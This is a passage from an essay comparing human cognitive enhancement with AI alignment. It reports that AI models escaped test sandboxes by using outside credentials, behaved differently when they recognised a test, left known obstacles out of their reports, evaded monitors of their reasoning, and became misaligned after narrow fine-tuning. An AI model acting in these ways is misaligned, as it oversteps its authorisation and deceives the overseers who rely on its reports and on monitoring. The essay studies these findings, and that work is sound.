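Trained AI also provides some evidence about whether people can preserve something they don't understand. Every few months, developers produce a more capable model and test whether it still behaves acceptably. The clinic would do much the same. The comparison isn't exact, because a new model isn't simply a cleverer version of the old one, and developers try to improve its behaviour as well as preserve what was already good.

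### What developers found in 2026

Anthropic tests whether its models will break out of a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. So developers can greatly reduce one kind of bad behaviour without a theory of preference, even as their models become more capable.

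That is still some way from dependable. A model that escaped at 3.1 per cent of independent opportunities would have only about a 4 per cent chance of getting through a hundred of them without escaping. (Ordinary work presumably offers fewer temptations than tests designed to provide them.)

Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved better because it knew it was in a test. It was more likely than earlier Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

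Anthropic also looked for this in the models' internal activity. An investigator with tools for reading that activity reviewed transcripts of behavioural tests, and a judge scored them. The judge found that the model had treated the situation as a test, and that this had shaped a real choice, in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, another recent model, and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

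Test awareness probably doesn't explain most of the fall in escapes. Opus 5.5 escaped in 3.3 per cent of scenarios, far fewer than Mythos 5.1, although awareness shaped the two models' choices about equally often. But the awareness figures come from different tests, so this is only weak evidence.

OpenAI has had mixed results too. It describes alignment as its "primary lever" for preventing misbehaviour, with monitoring as an extra layer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misaligned behaviour roughly half as often as a model called Sol. But OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorisation or how it told users what it had done.

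OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary that quotes OpenAI's safety report, notes that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A more capable version can therefore lose some of the good behaviour of an earlier one, even when its developers are looking for problems.

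Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1. It had become less certain after its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk was still low for Mythos 5.2, but called ratings of this kind "a function of vibes". A clinic without a theory of preference might have to rate its treatments in much the same way, from many test results and somebody's overall impression.

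### Changing one thing in a trained mind

The clinic would particularly like to know whether changing one part of a mind also changes its values. Researchers have tried something similar with AI by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on selected examples. In 2025, Betley and his colleagues reported that fine-tuning a model on something narrow, such as computer code with security flaws, could make it behave badly on tasks unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

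*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a follow-up in which researchers fine-tuned the model Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data. The share of its test answers that counted as misaligned rose from zero to 40.7 per cent, and its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

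The researchers then tried to repair the fine-tuned model by adding a pattern of internal activity that they had found to be associated with honesty in the original version. Its honesty score rose to 74.6 per cent with one method and 79.4 per cent with another, well above where it had started. But the share of misaligned answers fell only to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent.

The honesty pattern still worked after the fine-tuning, which is encouraging for the clinic because something learned from the original mind can remain useful after the mind changes. But making the model more honest than before didn't repair everything else. If the clinic measured and corrected only the woman's honesty, she might become scrupulously truthful but remain rather cold towards her children.

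Emergent misalignment also affects some questions much more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity as it read each question before fine-tuning to partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task equally well and led to better behavior elsewhere. If upgrades worked like this, engineers might foresee some side effects but be unable to avoid them just by changing the pace of the upgrade.

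There are good reasons to doubt that upgrades would work like this. The researchers trained the model on examples of bad practice and didn't make it more intelligent, so it is more like an employee who becomes generally dishonest at a crooked firm than a patient with a better memory. The clinic has no reason to train the woman in anything harmful.

A language model also differs from a brain in ways that probably matter here. Developers adjust the same network to give it both its abilities and its good behaviour, and the good behaviour may be fairly superficial. The woman's love for her children depends on a body, hormones and decades of family life, and patients like EVR show that human brains keep intelligence and social conduct partly separate. The experiments measure answers to questions, so they can't show what a model would care about on reflection, if it cares about anything. But they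 show that a narrow change can have broad effects in at least one kind of complicated system, so the clinic has a reason to test even the values it didn't intend to change.

### Which would come first

By March 2023 Shulman thought enhancement would probably do little before advanced AI arrived. He thought much of what makes some people cleverer happens early in brain development, too soon for an implant to help. He didn't think faster communication with computers would help much either, because people are limited more by how fast they think. Genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect. Since enhanced people couldn't keep up with AI for long, they would have to help early, for example by making better decisions about the first advanced systems.

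He did suggest one unusual use for brain implants, as lie detectors that might let American and Chinese leaders convince each other that they were keeping a treaty on AI. Such implants could give people more time without making anyone cleverer.

Shulman was replying to *We have to Upgrade*, a post whose author guessed that humans would need about 15 years to upgrade themselves but would lose control of AI in about six. Other readers thought 15 years was far too optimistic. One, who had left a neuroscience doctorate, expected substantial enhancement to take 50 to 75 years. Another said that even a method that already worked on chimpanzees would probably take 15 years to adapt and test adequately on people. This reader could imagine upgrades within 30 years, but mostly if superintelligent AI arrived first and didn't kill everyone.

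AI research has sped up since then. Mowshowitz reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that research and development inside Anthropic is going about 1.9 times as fast as it otherwise would, and possibly up to three times as fast. If either rate held, the 20 years a child needs to grow up would contain between 38 and 60 years of AI research at the old speed. (It is only an estimate for one company, and the rate could easily rise or fall.)

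Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that its new model solved two open problems in black hole physics and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. These are the companies' own assessments, but they make it hard to assume that further advances in AI will have to wait for a new generation of researchers.

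Benson-Tilsen thinks there is still a substantial chance of having enhanced researchers ready before advanced AI arrives. He has suggested that with $200 million to $1 billion, scientists could plausibly have a strong genetic method within five or ten years. If work started now, the first enhanced children would then reach 20 in the early to middle 2050s. In principle, implants or signalling molecules could work much sooner. He also argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if it will probably be late. If advanced AI has a 2 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, having enhanced researchers ready a year earlier gives them roughly a 2 per cent better chance of being in time.

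The reader Benson-Tilsen was answering expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that. The reader thought enhancement would take about 50 years, because doctors would want to see one slightly altered generation grow up safely before attempting anything stronger. After Benson-Tilsen replied, the reader went from saying enhancement would "very clearly" be slower than superintelligence to saying this was quite likely. If superintelligence were 30 years away, one enhanced generation might just reach adulthood first, provided that work on the method started soon and went well.

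A deliberate slowdown would help, but genetic enhancement would need a pause lasting decades, and recent pauses have been short. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI briefly paused training its most capable systems after a series of security incidents and resumed once it had cut off their internet access.

Benson-Tilsen hopes that enhancement could weaken the case for rushing to build advanced AI, because many people defend AI as the way to cure cancer and solve other problems that are too hard for us. If cleverer people could solve them within a reasonable time, we would give up less by banning AI. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that developers build AI because they think they can, and because they expect it to be cheaper than clever humans and available much sooner. The critic is probably right about many developers, but the voters and politicians who would have to support a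 ban might still find Benson-Tilsen's argument persuasive.

AI could also come first and then help people upgrade. Shulman thought emulation was a relatively promising project for early advanced AI to work on, since uploads could gradually become superintelligent themselves. In 2009, Yudkowsky suggested leaving the upgrading to a Friendly AI, which would judge each change by the person's own values.

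But anyone who had a Friendly AI would already have solved the problem that upgrading was supposed to help with, and the woman could then have her ten changes simply because she wanted them. Shulman warned people against giving an advanced AI access to their brains if they don't trust it. As with untrustworthy emulations, people could use a partly trusted AI for work they can check, but they couldn't rely on it to tell them whether a rewritten circuit had left the woman's love for her children intact.
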